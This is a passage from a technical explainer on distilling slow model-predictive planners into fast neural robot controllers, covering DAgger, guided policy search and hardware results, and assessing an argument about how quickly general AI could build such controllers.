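# Distilling slow planning into fast robot controllers, and how quickly AI could build them

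## Slow planners, fast controllers and the argument that links them

In robotics, distillation means training a fast neural network to reproduce the decisions of a slower system that chooses its actions better. The slow system, called the teacher, may compare thousands of possible motions before choosing one. The fast network, called the student, skips the search and computes an action directly from the latest sensor readings. Engineers use distillation because robots often have to act quickly. For example, a legged robot would fall over if it took two seconds to work out where to put its foot.

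Distillation is also relevant to how soon AI could act well in the physical world. General AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can reason about many tasks but respond too slowly to steer a fast-moving machine. If such a model could build fast controllers for itself, its slowness might matter little. That possibility depends on several separate claims about robots, training and AI, each of which needs its own evidence.

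### The control loop

A robot acts by repeating a cycle in which sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a controller picks a command, and the motors carry it out. The controller can be a neural network, an optimiser or ordinary code. For example, a robot arm on a workbench might have to pick up a plate and put it in a tote, an open storage box. On each cycle, cameras capture new images, sensors measure the joint angles, and the controller commands the gripper's next small movement.

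Two quantities describe the timing. Control frequency is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) defines latency as the time from capturing a measurement to the resulting command taking effect, including computing, communication and motor response. A high frequency does not guarantee a low latency. Many recent controllers predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the next prediction. An arm carrying out a chunk may receive fifty commands a second while the last of them is based on an image half a second old. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, which is enough to hit the rim of the tote before any correction arrives.

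The speed a control loop needs depends on what it controls, and balance is the hardest case. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of several robots and estimated that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 Hz, or a new command every 12 milliseconds. The models managed less than one call per second. Lee describes a humanoid that revises its whole-body plan about 90 times a second and passes the result to even faster feedback at the motors. Some humanoid designs run their balancing layer at around a thousand cycles a second, according to the newsletter article *Slow Token, Fast Action*.

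Arm motion needs less frequent updates, and decisions about the task need them less often still. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that stack several controllers. In its examples, the network that produces the motion runs at 30 to 200 Hz. A larger model above it updates its guidance two to ten times a second, or in one case sends a new instruction about once a second. For the plate, the lower network would steer the gripper towards the rim, and the upper model would decide that the plate comes before the mug.

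A fixed arm also tolerates delay better than legs do. It has no balance to lose, as Berman and colleagues point out, so it can stop with the plate in its gripper and wait for the next command. Over much of the plate task, a slow controller would only waste time. The controller has to respond by a deadline again when something moves by itself, such as a plate that starts to slip or a tote on a conveyor belt.

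### Planners, policies and where policies come from

A planner chooses actions by searching or optimising over possible futures each time it must decide. The standard form in robotics is model predictive control (MPC). At every cycle the planner estimates the current state $x_0$, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and the plate, and looks for the sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

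$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \Phi(x_N) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) \quad \text{where} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i).$$

The model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and command. The cost $\ell$ penalises undesirable steps, such as those that bring the plate near the rim or waste effort, and $\Phi$ penalises a bad position at the end of the plan. Real versions add limits on joint angles and motor forces. The robot carries out only $u_0$, then measures and plans again, so it can respond if somebody nudges the tote.

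According to Lee, estimation, solving and communication must together take less than one cycle, with some margin left over. Every cycle has to meet this limit, because a single overrun sends the robot a command meant for a state it has already left.

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses directly to an action. Evaluating it takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and no search. Most of the computing happens once, during training, and every later use benefits from it.

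An MPC planner also defines a policy, a rule from states to actions. For any state $x$, it returns the first command of the best plan it can find from there, so $\kappa(x) = u_0^*(x)$. Evaluating this rule takes a lot of computation, so distillation fits a faster function to it. A function of the state alone can't always match the planner exactly, even in principle. A planner with limited time usually starts from its previous plan, and Lee notes that its answer then depends on stored solver data as well as on the state.

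Engineers train policies in two main ways. Imitation learning uses examples from a teacher, which might be a planner or a person steering the arm by remote control (teleoperation). In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict the teacher's action from an observation. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no teacher. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, perhaps one point when the plate is in the tote and a deduction for hard knocks. Training then adjusts the policy to make high total rewards more likely.

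Trial and error breaks plates, so much of it takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. Many simulators advance their clock only after the controller has returned an action. A planner that needs a minute per decision can therefore put simulated plates into simulated totes at what looks like full speed, and the recorded actions can be used to train a student. The same pause can also make a controller look far more usable than it is. Berman and colleagues deliberately paused their simulator between model calls, and they present their results as an upper limit on what the models could do in real time. Even with the timing right, a controller can behave differently on the physical robot because friction, motors and cameras never quite match their simulated versions. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

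A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate in the tote", to robot actions. *RT2* describes an early VLA, made by taking a model that had learned from web images and text and training it further on a mixture of robot recordings and web tasks, such as answering questions about pictures. The robot could then act on the request "pick up the extinct animal". VLAs show that a policy can be slow. *UniFS* (2026) puts the control frequency of those built on large vision-language models at 1 to 10 Hz, well below what stable control in a changing scene usually needs. Action chunks can raise the command rate, but the robot still can't react to anything new until the next prediction.

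A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little human help. It can write the controller itself. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach, in which the model writes an executable program that might find the plate in the image, compute a grasp, lift, move and open the gripper. A coding agent can also run the development work around a controller. *ENPIRE* (2026) has agents work on real robots, where they repeatedly reset the scene, run the policy, check the outcome and refine the next attempt.

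### The comparison with human thought

Psychologists' dual-process theories distinguish slow, deliberate thought (System 2) from fast, automatic thought (System 1), and roboticists have adopted the labels. Qin and colleagues use System 2 for models and programs that plan over tasks, and System 1 for learned policies that react at control rate. In these terms, distillation looks like practice, which turns deliberate choices into habit, as when a learner driver who thinks about every gear change eventually changes gear while talking.

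The two-speed picture is misleading in a few ways, the first being that two speeds are too few. *Ultra Instinct* (Jang, 2025) describes a "frequency spectrum" of decisions, in which people choose where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second, while the force control in turning a page runs too fast for conscious thought to follow. Robots also work at a range of speeds, and Qin and colleagues add a System 0 for conventional control mathematics.

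A larger difference is where the fast behaviour comes from. Nobody learns to turn a page by deliberately working out the finger forces and then speeding them up, because the page keeps moving while they think. A simulation can be paused, so a planner can spend a minute on each hundredth of a second of a plate slipping from a grasp and give the student a worked answer for every one. The human comparison therefore understates what the method can teach, but it overstates how well the resulting policy can handle surprises. A driver who meets ice can go back to thinking, whereas a policy on its own has no search to fall back on. If the plate lands somewhere strange, the arm will carry on with whatever the network outputs unless the engineers have kept a planner connected or built in a check.

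### The argument in seven premises

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes nearly the whole argument. It argues that an AI able to do essentially all remote work could probably learn to operate robots too, since remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. The essay acknowledges that large models are at present too slow for the fast control loop. It argues that this is probably not a hard limit, because models may come to run many times faster than people, and because developers could specialise them or give them separate tools for fine motor control. One copy can also pass on whatever it learns to others. As a rough guide to how quickly such learning might happen, the essay notes that a person operating an unfamiliar machine becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.

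Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that people who make such predictions rarely say exactly what has to be solved, and that improving robot software requires slow, expensive trials in the real world. A reader replied under the article that people can pilot almost any teleoperated robot after a few hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly count as the product of an intelligence explosion. Both have a point, but they are partly discussing different things, since the article is about robotics research and the reply is about piloting robots.

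The version below is more specific and stronger than the one in the LessWrong essay, with distillation as the proposed mechanism and a claimed timescale of hours or days.

1. A planner's decisions can be turned into a policy that runs fast. For the plate, a network would have to produce within milliseconds roughly the movement that the planner found after seconds of search.

2. The policy holds up when its own mistakes lead it somewhere new. Suppose every example shows the gripper coming down squarely over the rim. A student that drifts a centimetre to the left soon receives camera views that none of its examples contained. The name for this mismatch between training and use is distribution shift.

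3. The policy can act from the robot's own sensors, on hardware. In simulation a planner can read off the plate's exact position and its friction, which is privileged information, available in training and missing in use. The real arm has a camera, and its own gripper may block the view. It also has to cross the sim-to-real gap.

4. The policy loses little compared with the planner. If somebody leaves a bottle standing in the tote, a planner with a suitable model can work out a new path on the spot. The policy has only what training put into it. How much loss counts as "little" depends on the job, and a dropped plate costs less than a dropped car battery.

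5. A general AI can supply the teacher, itself or through tools. It might choose the arm's movements directly while a simulator waits. It might instead write an MPC planner, or design the reward for a teacher that learns by RL. The second route asks for skill in software and physics more than for any feel for plates, so a model could fail at direct control and still satisfy this premise.

6. The AI can do the building and testing in hours or days. That time has to cover the simulation, the training, the trials on the real arm and the repairs after the first failures. Simulated trials can run in parallel by the thousand. One real arm drops plates one at a time, and somebody or something has to put each plate back.

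7. Many such controllers add up to general physical competence. After the plate come mugs, wet cloths and stuck drawers. A robot with a thousand separate skills also needs a way to choose among them, to pass from one to the next without dropping anything, and to detect that the current one is failing.

Premises 1 to 4 concern distillation itself and would be worth testing even if no general AI existed. A laboratory could satisfy all four with human engineers and five years of work, but that would not show that the work could be done quickly. Premises 5 and 6 concern the AI and how quickly the work gets done. Premise 7 extends the conclusion from single tasks to physical work in general. If only premise 7 failed, the outcome would still be considerable. Factories could give a robot arm a new job within days, but no robot could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

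If all seven held, robotics would largely stop being a separate and slower problem for AI. A system that was good at reasoning and programming could build working controllers for an unfamiliar robot within days and copy them to every robot of the same build. The delay between capable thinking and capable physical action would then depend mainly on computing power and on the number and quality of the robots, since a controller can't give a hand strength or a sense of touch that it lacks. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a feedback loop that might come next, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The loop requires sufficiently advanced robotics, and controllers that could be built quickly and cheaply would supply part of that.

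The argument could also fail even if AI becomes physically skilled, because another route to that skill needs no distilled controller. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, imagines language models in the cloud controlling any robot with an internet connection, with no model tuned to the particular machine. Physical ability could then spread to factory arms and cars through software updates. Isola grants that the delay between commands is still long and that such control may be less reliable than established systems. A faster general model would shorten the delay and so remove much of the need for a distilled controller.

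## Turning a planner's choices into a policy

The argument's first premise is that a planner's decisions can be turned into a fast policy. The usual method is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning, with the planner's commands as the labels. Engineers have built controllers this way for balancing machines, robot arms and power electronics.

### The planner's problem and the student's

The MPC problem set out earlier needs one addition, the constraints, which are the limits that the robot must respect. The planner may choose only plans in which every step satisfies

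$$g(x_i,u_i) \le 0.$$

Suppose a cart on a short rail has a pole hinged on top and a motor that drives the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The cost $\ell$ grows as the pole leans and as the motor works harder. The model $f$ contains the equations of motion. The constraints $g$ keep the cart on the rail and the motor within its power. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (2024) uses 25 steps of 160 milliseconds, or four seconds, in a cart-and-pole experiment. A longer horizon lets the planner account for events further ahead, but the problem takes longer to solve.

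The student has to reproduce only the first command of each plan, $\kappa(x)$. The engineer draws states $x^1, \dots, x^n$ from some distribution $D$, solves the MPC problem at each, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network $\pi_\theta$ to minimise the average squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\| \pi_\theta(x^j) - \kappa(x^j) \right\|^2 .$$

The choice of $D$ matters a great deal because of distribution shift. A common remedy, DAgger, adds states that the student itself reaches.

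Squared error also penalises mistakes of the same size equally everywhere. In the middle of the rail, driving the cart slightly too hard does little harm, but near the end it may run the cart into the stop. Ghezzi (2025), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC*, a lecture for a school on control, describes a loss that accounts for this. It fixes the first command to whatever the network outputs, lets the planner choose the remaining commands, and uses the resulting total cost as the training error. This penalises mistakes in proportion to the harm they do, but training has to solve a new optimisation problem whenever it evaluates a new output. An option that needs less computation is to train the network to match both the best command and how that command would change if the state changed slightly. Many solvers can compute this slope from each solution.

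### Paying for the computation in advance

Suppose the planner needs 50 milliseconds for each decision about the pole, and the control loop allows 10. (These numbers are illustrative.) The planner is five times too slow to balance the pole, but it has no deadline when it labels stored states. Labelling 100,000 states takes

$$100{,}000 \times 0.05 \text{ s} = 5{,}000 \text{ s},$$

which is about 83 minutes on one processor core. The states don't depend on one another, so fifty cores would finish in under two minutes.

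A suitable network might have four inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and one output. Evaluating it takes $4 \times 128 + 128 \times 128 + 128 = 17{,}024$ multiplications. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second can do these in about 17 microseconds. Even with software overhead, the network should produce its output in a fraction of a millisecond.

At 100 decisions a second, the controller takes less than 17 minutes of balancing to make 100,000 decisions, as many as the planner labelled. Each further decision takes almost no computation. If the engineer changes the cost function, the constraints or the robot, the planner has to produce new labels, because the old ones reflect choices it made for the previous setup.

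### What real pendulums needed

In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) carried out a harder version of this exercise on a Furuta pendulum, a machine in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it, and the planner minimizes the time this takes. The planner needed 114 milliseconds per decision on average but 733 at worst, and the worst case limited it to about 1.4 decisions a second.

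The distilled network took 0.41 milliseconds on average on a laptop's graphics processor and never more than 1 millisecond, which is fast enough to make a thousand decisions a second. On the laptop's main processor, it averaged 4.8 milliseconds, but its worst case of 10.6 would just miss the 10-millisecond deadline in the illustrative example. The network has three hidden layers of 512 units, so it is larger than the one in that example.

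In simulation, from 1,000 random starting states, the network succeeded almost as often as the planner (95.7% against 95.8%), but it took longer to get the pendulum upright, with a median of 1.62 seconds against 1.35. On the physical machine, the network ran at 250 Hz. It swung the pendulum up and held it there, nearly following the path predicted in simulation. However, the motor command oscillated rapidly near the top, which De Baecke and colleagues attribute to sensor noise and errors in the model.

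This took about 1.19 million labelled points, even though the machine's state is only four numbers. One reason is that the fastest swing-up drives the motor hard one way and then abruptly hard the other way, and a smooth network needs many examples close to each switch to reproduce it. Another is that the labels can conflict. From nearly identical states, the solver may find a clockwise swing or an anticlockwise one. A network trained on squared error averages the two and may hardly move the arm. De Baecke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight to examples whose predicted time to the goal was longer than that of their neighbours. More attempts failed without the weighting, but it can't settle a conflict between two equally fast swings.

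The network also estimated the time remaining to the goal, which reduced the number of labels needed. Along an optimal path, this estimate should fall by one at each time step. Where it stalled or jumped, the planner provided new examples. This method matched the performance of ordinary DAgger with less than half the data and about a third of the training time.

Labelling can take far longer than 50 milliseconds a state, so 83 minutes on one core is a favourable case. The cart-and-pole dataset in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* holds 368,000 states and took over 12,000 core hours, or roughly two minutes of one core's time per state. The solver had to restart from random guesses and also computed slopes to high accuracy. A cluster of a thousand cores would still finish in half a day, which is feasible for a laboratory. Fitting the network takes less time. In *Neural Horizon Model Predictive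 Control* (2024) it took about ten minutes per network, and the experimenters trained each network ten times and kept the best five.

Other hardware tests had similar results. In *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024), a network running at 1,000 Hz balanced a physical cart and pole about as well as its planner did at 50 Hz, and it responded sooner when the target position changed. On a simulated race car, the network's laps were 10% slower than the planner's, but its largest deviation from the racing line was smaller. Distillation can also let robots run controllers on onboard processors too weak to solve the MPC problem in real time, as in *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025).

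Premise 1 is well supported for machines like these, which have few state variables, accurate sensors and equations of motion that engineers can write down. A plate slipping between two fingers has none of these advantages. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that the imitation of MPC has reached only a few hardware applications despite a large body of theory. They say its main practical attractions are speed and a constant running time. The Furuta planner's worst case shows why a constant running time matters.

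Constraints need separate treatment. The planner keeps the cart on the rail because the constraint $g$ is part of its problem, but the squared error does not include $g$. A network with a small average error can still send a command that breaks a limit. De Baecke and colleagues added a penalty for such commands during training and put a safety filter after the network, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Such a filter needs a model of the machine and a known set of safe states.

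### Exact rules for linear systems

If the model and constraints are linear and the cost function is quadratic, engineers can use explicit MPC to compute the planner's entire rule exactly in advance and store it.

A one-step problem shows what the rule looks like. Let a position $x$ change to $x + u$, let the command $u$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the cost be $(x+u)^2 + u^2$. With no limit on $u$, the best command would be $-x/2$. When $x$ is greater than 2 this goes past the limit, so the best allowed command is $-1$. When $x$ is below $-2$ it is $1$. The rule therefore has three regions with a straight-line formula in each. Larger problems have the same structure, with $M$ regions:

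$$\kappa(x) = K_j x + d_j \quad \text{if} \quad H_j x \le h_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, M.$$

The controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's formula. It gives exactly the planner's answer with no optimisation at run time.

The difficulty is that the controller must store and search every region, and the number of regions grows quickly with the horizon and the number of motors. Each region corresponds to a particular set of limits being in force. With a ten-step horizon and one motor, each command may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ conceivable combinations, though most never occur. In *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (2019), the stored rule for an electrical circuit took 518 kilobytes. A network learned to approximate it from 5,000 samples, after about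 42 minutes of training on an ordinary processor.

Networks suit this job because many of them are also made of straight-line pieces. A common unit outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, and two such units reproduce the three-region rule exactly:

$$u = 1 - \max\left(0, \tfrac{x}{2} + 1\right) + \max\left(0, \tfrac{x}{2} - 1\right).$$

According to Ghezzi, one can calculate how many units and layers are enough to represent any given linear MPC rule exactly. He traces the neural approach to work by Parisini and Zoppoli in 1995, before explicit MPC was established. They used a single wide layer, and the method stayed limited to small systems. Deep learning revived it because the number of regions a network can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers. A formula in Ghezzi's lecture implies that each added layer multiplies the number of regions by at least 25 when there are two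 state variables and ten units per layer.

When the model is nonlinear, as it is for a swinging pole, the planner's rule can't be written exactly as a finite list of straight-line pieces, so engineers can only approximate it.

### Guided policy search

Guided policy search changes the teacher as well as the student, whereas all the methods so far keep the teacher fixed. According to *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013), the first version used a trajectory optimiser to generate good example motions. The network first copied these motions, then improved its own expected reward. Later versions replaced the second stage with more supervised learning.

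Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, applied the method to a PR2, a robot with two arms, using a network that mapped camera images directly to motor torques. Their teachers were simple local controllers, each good at the task from only one starting arrangement. In slightly simplified form, the method looks for local controllers $p$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ that solve

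$$\min_{p,\,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_t \ell(x_t,u_t)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad p(u_t \mid x_t) = \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t) \text{ for all } t.$$

The teachers' motions should be cheap, and the policy should act just as the teachers do. Since no one can satisfy both demands at once from a standing start, the method alternates between them:

1. Choose several starting arrangements, such as different positions of a bottle. Give each one a local controller whose command is a linear function of the state, with different coefficients at each time step.
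2. Run the local controllers on the robot and record what happens. Fit a simple model of how the state changes along each motion.
3. Use that model to improve each local controller. The quantity to minimise is the task cost plus a penalty for disagreeing with the current network.
4. Train the network by supervised learning to output the local controllers' commands from camera images and joint readings.
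5. Increase the penalty where network and controllers still disagree. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times, then return to step 2 for new data.

The penalty usually starts small, at 0.01 in *Guided Policy Search Based Control of a High Dimensional Advanced Manufacturing Process* (2020), so that the local controllers can first find motions that work. As the penalty grows, it rules out motions that the network can't copy. For example, a local controller might screw on a bottle cap with a quick flick that depends on the exact position of the thread. If the network can't estimate that position from the image, the penalty pushes the controller towards a slower motion that tolerates some error.

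Levine and colleagues trained networks with about 92,000 parameters to screw a cap onto a bottle, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, place a coat hanger on a rack and get the claw of a toy hammer under a nail. Training took tens of minutes of motion on the real robot. It also used the objects' positions, which the finished policy had to infer from the image.

The alternation has weaker guarantees than its formula suggests. Montgomery (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, points out that it eventually converges to a local optimum, but that nobody could say how much the policy improves within a small number of rounds. His modified version guarantees improvement for simplified linear problems and bounds the error in general ones. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) reports that guided policy search needs more data than methods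 that rely fully on a learned model, but less than direct trial and error. Its advantage over the model-based methods is that it can handle large inputs such as images.

### Planners that search by sampling

Some planners don't use derivatives of the model. The cross-entropy method draws many random action sequences, simulates each one, keeps the best few and draws new sequences similar to them. After several rounds it usually has a good plan. It works well for contact between objects, where derivatives are unreliable, but simulating so many sequences makes it slow. Because the sampling is random, two searches from the same state may also return different plans, which makes it harder to train a policy to imitate them.

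Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues distilled policies from an improved version of this planner in *Extracting Strong Policies for Robotics Tasks from Zero-Order Trajectory Optimizers*. As in guided policy search, they added a cost term that draws the planner's samples towards the student's behaviour, and they collected new labels during training. Because an untrained student behaves badly, a strong pull towards it would ruin the planner's performance early in training, so they introduced a factor that adapts the strength of the pull.

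In a simulated pick-and-place task, the planner reached every goal and the policy reached many of them. The planner opened a door without trouble, and the policy opened it most of the time. The policy also learned to make a simulated humanoid stand up, but unlike the planner, it could not recover from most falls. Pinneri and colleagues attribute this to the many possible ways of falling. A standard RL method solved none of the three tasks. Two of them had sparse rewards, meaning the score changes only on success, so trial and error gave the RL method little to learn from, while the planner could supply complete examples. The humanoid result is a warning for premise 1, because a body with many joints can get into far more situations than a pendulum can.

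An air-hockey robot avoids some of this difficulty by distilling only one part of the planning. In *Distilling Contact Planning for Fast Trajectory Optimization in Robot Air Hockey*, Jankowski, Marić and colleagues (2024) mounted a mallet on a seven-joint KUKA arm. The robot must choose where to hit the puck, which means predicting its path through any bounces to the goal. It must also swing the arm to that point at speed without hitting a wall or lifting the mallet off the table. Choosing where to hit requires looking far ahead and was too slow to repeat during play, so they distilled that step. They kept MPC for the arm, partly because learned policies have trouble near the joint limits, where fast shots take place.

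The offline work started with a model of how the puck slides and bounces, fitted to 100 seconds of simulated play. For each of 3,000 puck states, the system tried 100 shooting angles $u$ and scored each by the estimated probability of a goal and the puck's expected speed. It then trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to give the best angle $\hat{u}$ a low "energy" $E$ and the other 99 a high one. Training increases the probability

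$$\tilde{p}(\hat{u} \mid s) = \frac{e^{-E(s,\hat{u})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} e^{-E(s,u_j)}}$$

that the network assigns to the best angle in puck state $s$. This form avoids the averaging problem of squared error. A direct shot and a shot off the side wall can both have low energy, while the useless angle between them has high energy.

During play the robot samples angles, looks up their energies and picks the lowest. This is still a search, but a very cheap one, because the network replaces the simulated path of the puck. The arm's planner then recomputes its motion 50 times a second. The robot made 100 shots with each controller:

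| Controller | Goals in simulation | Goals on the real table | Mean puck speed on the real table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, accuracy only | 93% | 78% | 1.72 m/s |
| Distilled, accuracy and some speed | 80% | 60% | 2.02 m/s |
| Distilled, speed favoured | 61% | 31% | 2.37 m/s |
| Conventional planning and control | 51% | 49% | 1.09 m/s |
| RL policy | 90% | 13% | 0.66 m/s |

On the real table, the more accurate versions beat both the RL policy and the conventional controller in accuracy and speed. The comparison with the RL policy is somewhat unfair, because that policy was trained in simulation and not tuned for the real table. The conventional controller was too slow, which is the problem distillation addresses. It could not recompute its shot 50 times a second, so it missed when the puck drifted during the swing.

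The speed-favouring version shows how a student inherits its teacher's errors. The planner accepted only angles with an estimated scoring chance above 50%, yet only 31% of shots went in, so the puck model was wrong or too confident about bounces. The problem was also unusually small, because Jankowski and colleagues reduced each shot to a single number, the angle. When a network trained on the same number of examples had to choose the mallet's full position and velocity, simulated accuracy fell from 80% to 51%. They acknowledge that most manipulation involves more dimensions and contacts that are harder to model. Even in this game, the robot planned its defensive moves by sampling during play instead of using a distilled policy, according to *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024).

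### Other ways to use or train a fast network

In most of machine learning, "distillation" means training a small network to imitate a larger one. The larger network, or teacher, already computes its answer in a single pass, so producing labels takes little compute, and the student is faster only because it is smaller. In a student project at Stanford, Yang used a large robot model to train small policies, which succeeded in 98% of attempts across 15 benchmark tasks, about as often as the teacher. This result supports premise 1 when the slow system is a large network. It is weaker evidence about planners, because a planner finds its answers by searching and the student has to produce them without a search.

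Cloning human demonstrations can use the same squared error, but people produce labels slowly. At ten decisions a second, 100,000 labels take almost three hours of continuous demonstration, and adding processors doesn't shorten that. A planner can compute an action for any state, but a person can't look at a pole frozen in an arbitrary position and say how hard to push the cart. The person's cost function is also unknown, which rules out Ghezzi's method of weighting mistakes by how much harm they do.

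RL from scratch scores the actions the policy tries but doesn't show it the correct ones. On Schoellig and colleagues' own cart and pole, for example, performance fluctuated during training and sometimes got worse, partly because the learner has to keep trying random actions. But RL doesn't need a good planner, and the planner's ability doesn't limit how good the policy can become. According to *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025), sampling planners running live on robots had produced impressive demonstrations but had not matched the best results from RL. For tasks where that is true, distilling a planner may give a worse controller than RL from scratch. Engineers can also combine the two methods by first training the policy to imitate the planner and then improving it with RL in an accurate simulator.

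A policy can also help a planner without replacing it. Optimisers tend to finish sooner and find better solutions when they start near a good one. In *Guided Policy Search using Sequential Convex Programming* (2021), a trained network drives a simulated copy of the system to produce a rough trajectory, which an optimiser then refines. This doesn't solve the timing problem by itself, because the optimiser still has to finish before the deadline. But the network's mistakes do less harm, since a bad first guess mainly makes the optimiser take longer, while a bad command from a distilled policy goes straight to the motors unless a filter stops it.

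## How a copied policy's errors compound, and the remedies

A distilled policy usually learns mostly from states the planner reached, but once it controls the robot, its own commands determine which states come next. Premise 2, that the policy still works when its mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, depends on whether its errors then shrink or compound.

### Why a 1% error rate can still mean failure

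*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives an upper bound on the damage a copied policy's errors can do. The bound applies to a task of $T$ steps, each scored from 0 (no problem) to 1 (complete failure). On the states the teacher visits, the student picks a different action from the teacher with average probability $\varepsilon$.

1. Until its first mistake, the student does exactly what the teacher would do, so it is still in the teacher's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the student's error rate on the teacher's states at that step.
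2. After a mistake, the student may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and $\varepsilon$ gives no information about what it does there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which comes to at most $T$.
3. Multiplying the chance by the damage and adding over all steps gives at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t T = T \cdot T\varepsilon$.

If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the student and $\pi^*$ the teacher, then

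$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. No policy can incur a cost above 100 in 100 steps, so the bound doesn't rule out total failure.

Step 2 is pessimistic because it counts a late mistake as heavily as an early one. But a student that has a 1% chance of erring at each step and can never recover still spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps in failure. In some known problems, the harm from errors does grow with the square of the task length, so when errors are rare, doubling the length roughly quadruples the harm.

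### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples in the states that the student itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student drive, and record every state it visits. In early rounds the teacher may take over for some of the steps, so that a poor student doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.
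3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever student performs best in a separate test.

The bound for a student trained this way comes from handing control back to the teacher at different times. Compare a run in which the student acts for $t$ steps before the teacher takes over with a run in which it acts for only $t-1$. The two differ in a single action. If the student chose the teacher's action there, they cost the same. If it didn't, call the largest possible difference $u$. The student errs with probability $\varepsilon$, now measured on its own states, so each extra step under its control adds at most $u\varepsilon$ on average. Going from no student steps to all $T$ of them gives

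$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most $1 \times u$.

The recovery constant $u$ depends on the task. If the student moves a plate slightly off course and the planner could correct that in three steps, $u$ is about 3. If the student drops the plate and it breaks, even a perfect planner can't finish the task, so $u$ may be close to 100 and the new bound no better than the old one.

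The linear bound also requires a low error rate on the states the student visits. These are more varied than the teacher's, so it may be harder to train one network to reach 1% error on them. The number of rounds the theory requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, meaning one with a single, well-defined minimum, which deep networks don't have. The theory therefore explains why DAgger should help, but only experiments can show how many rounds a particular robot needs.

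A planner suits step 3 better than a human demonstrator because it can compute a command for any state. One of the first tests of DAgger used a near-optimal planner as the teacher for the video game Super Mario Bros.

In *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (2023), Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues measured how much it helps to train on the student's own states when the teacher is MPC. They simulated unstable linear systems in which uncorrected deviations grow by about 10% per step. They used forward training, an older method by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate network for each time step on the states that the earlier networks lead to. With five state variables and 30 steps, the objective that MPC minimises was more than 240 times as large under behaviour cloning as under the planner, even after 900 demonstrations. Forward training came within 13% of the planner's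 value after 450 demonstrations. Training one network per step is impractical for long tasks, and DAgger avoids this by training a single network for all steps.

### A test on a pneumatic arm

*Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (Samuel and Verma, 2026) applied DAgger to a machine that is harder to control, though only in simulation. Each segment of the arm has a motorised joint and a folded bellows that lengthens under air pressure. The arm has 500 control steps (2.5 seconds) to bring its tip within 10 mm of a goal and keep it there for 20 consecutive steps (a tenth of a second).

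Samuel and Verma first tried model-free RL, which uses no equations for the robot. It reached 74.2% of goals with one segment but only 46.8% with two. Larger networks, eight million training steps, three graded training programmes and several changes to the inputs and actions did not help. They blame credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier command caused a later success. Air pressure builds up gradually, and a lengthening bellows also shifts the weight on the joints below it, so a command's effects appear late and mixed with those of other commands. When they removed the pressure dynamics from the simulation, success with two segments rose to 85.0%.

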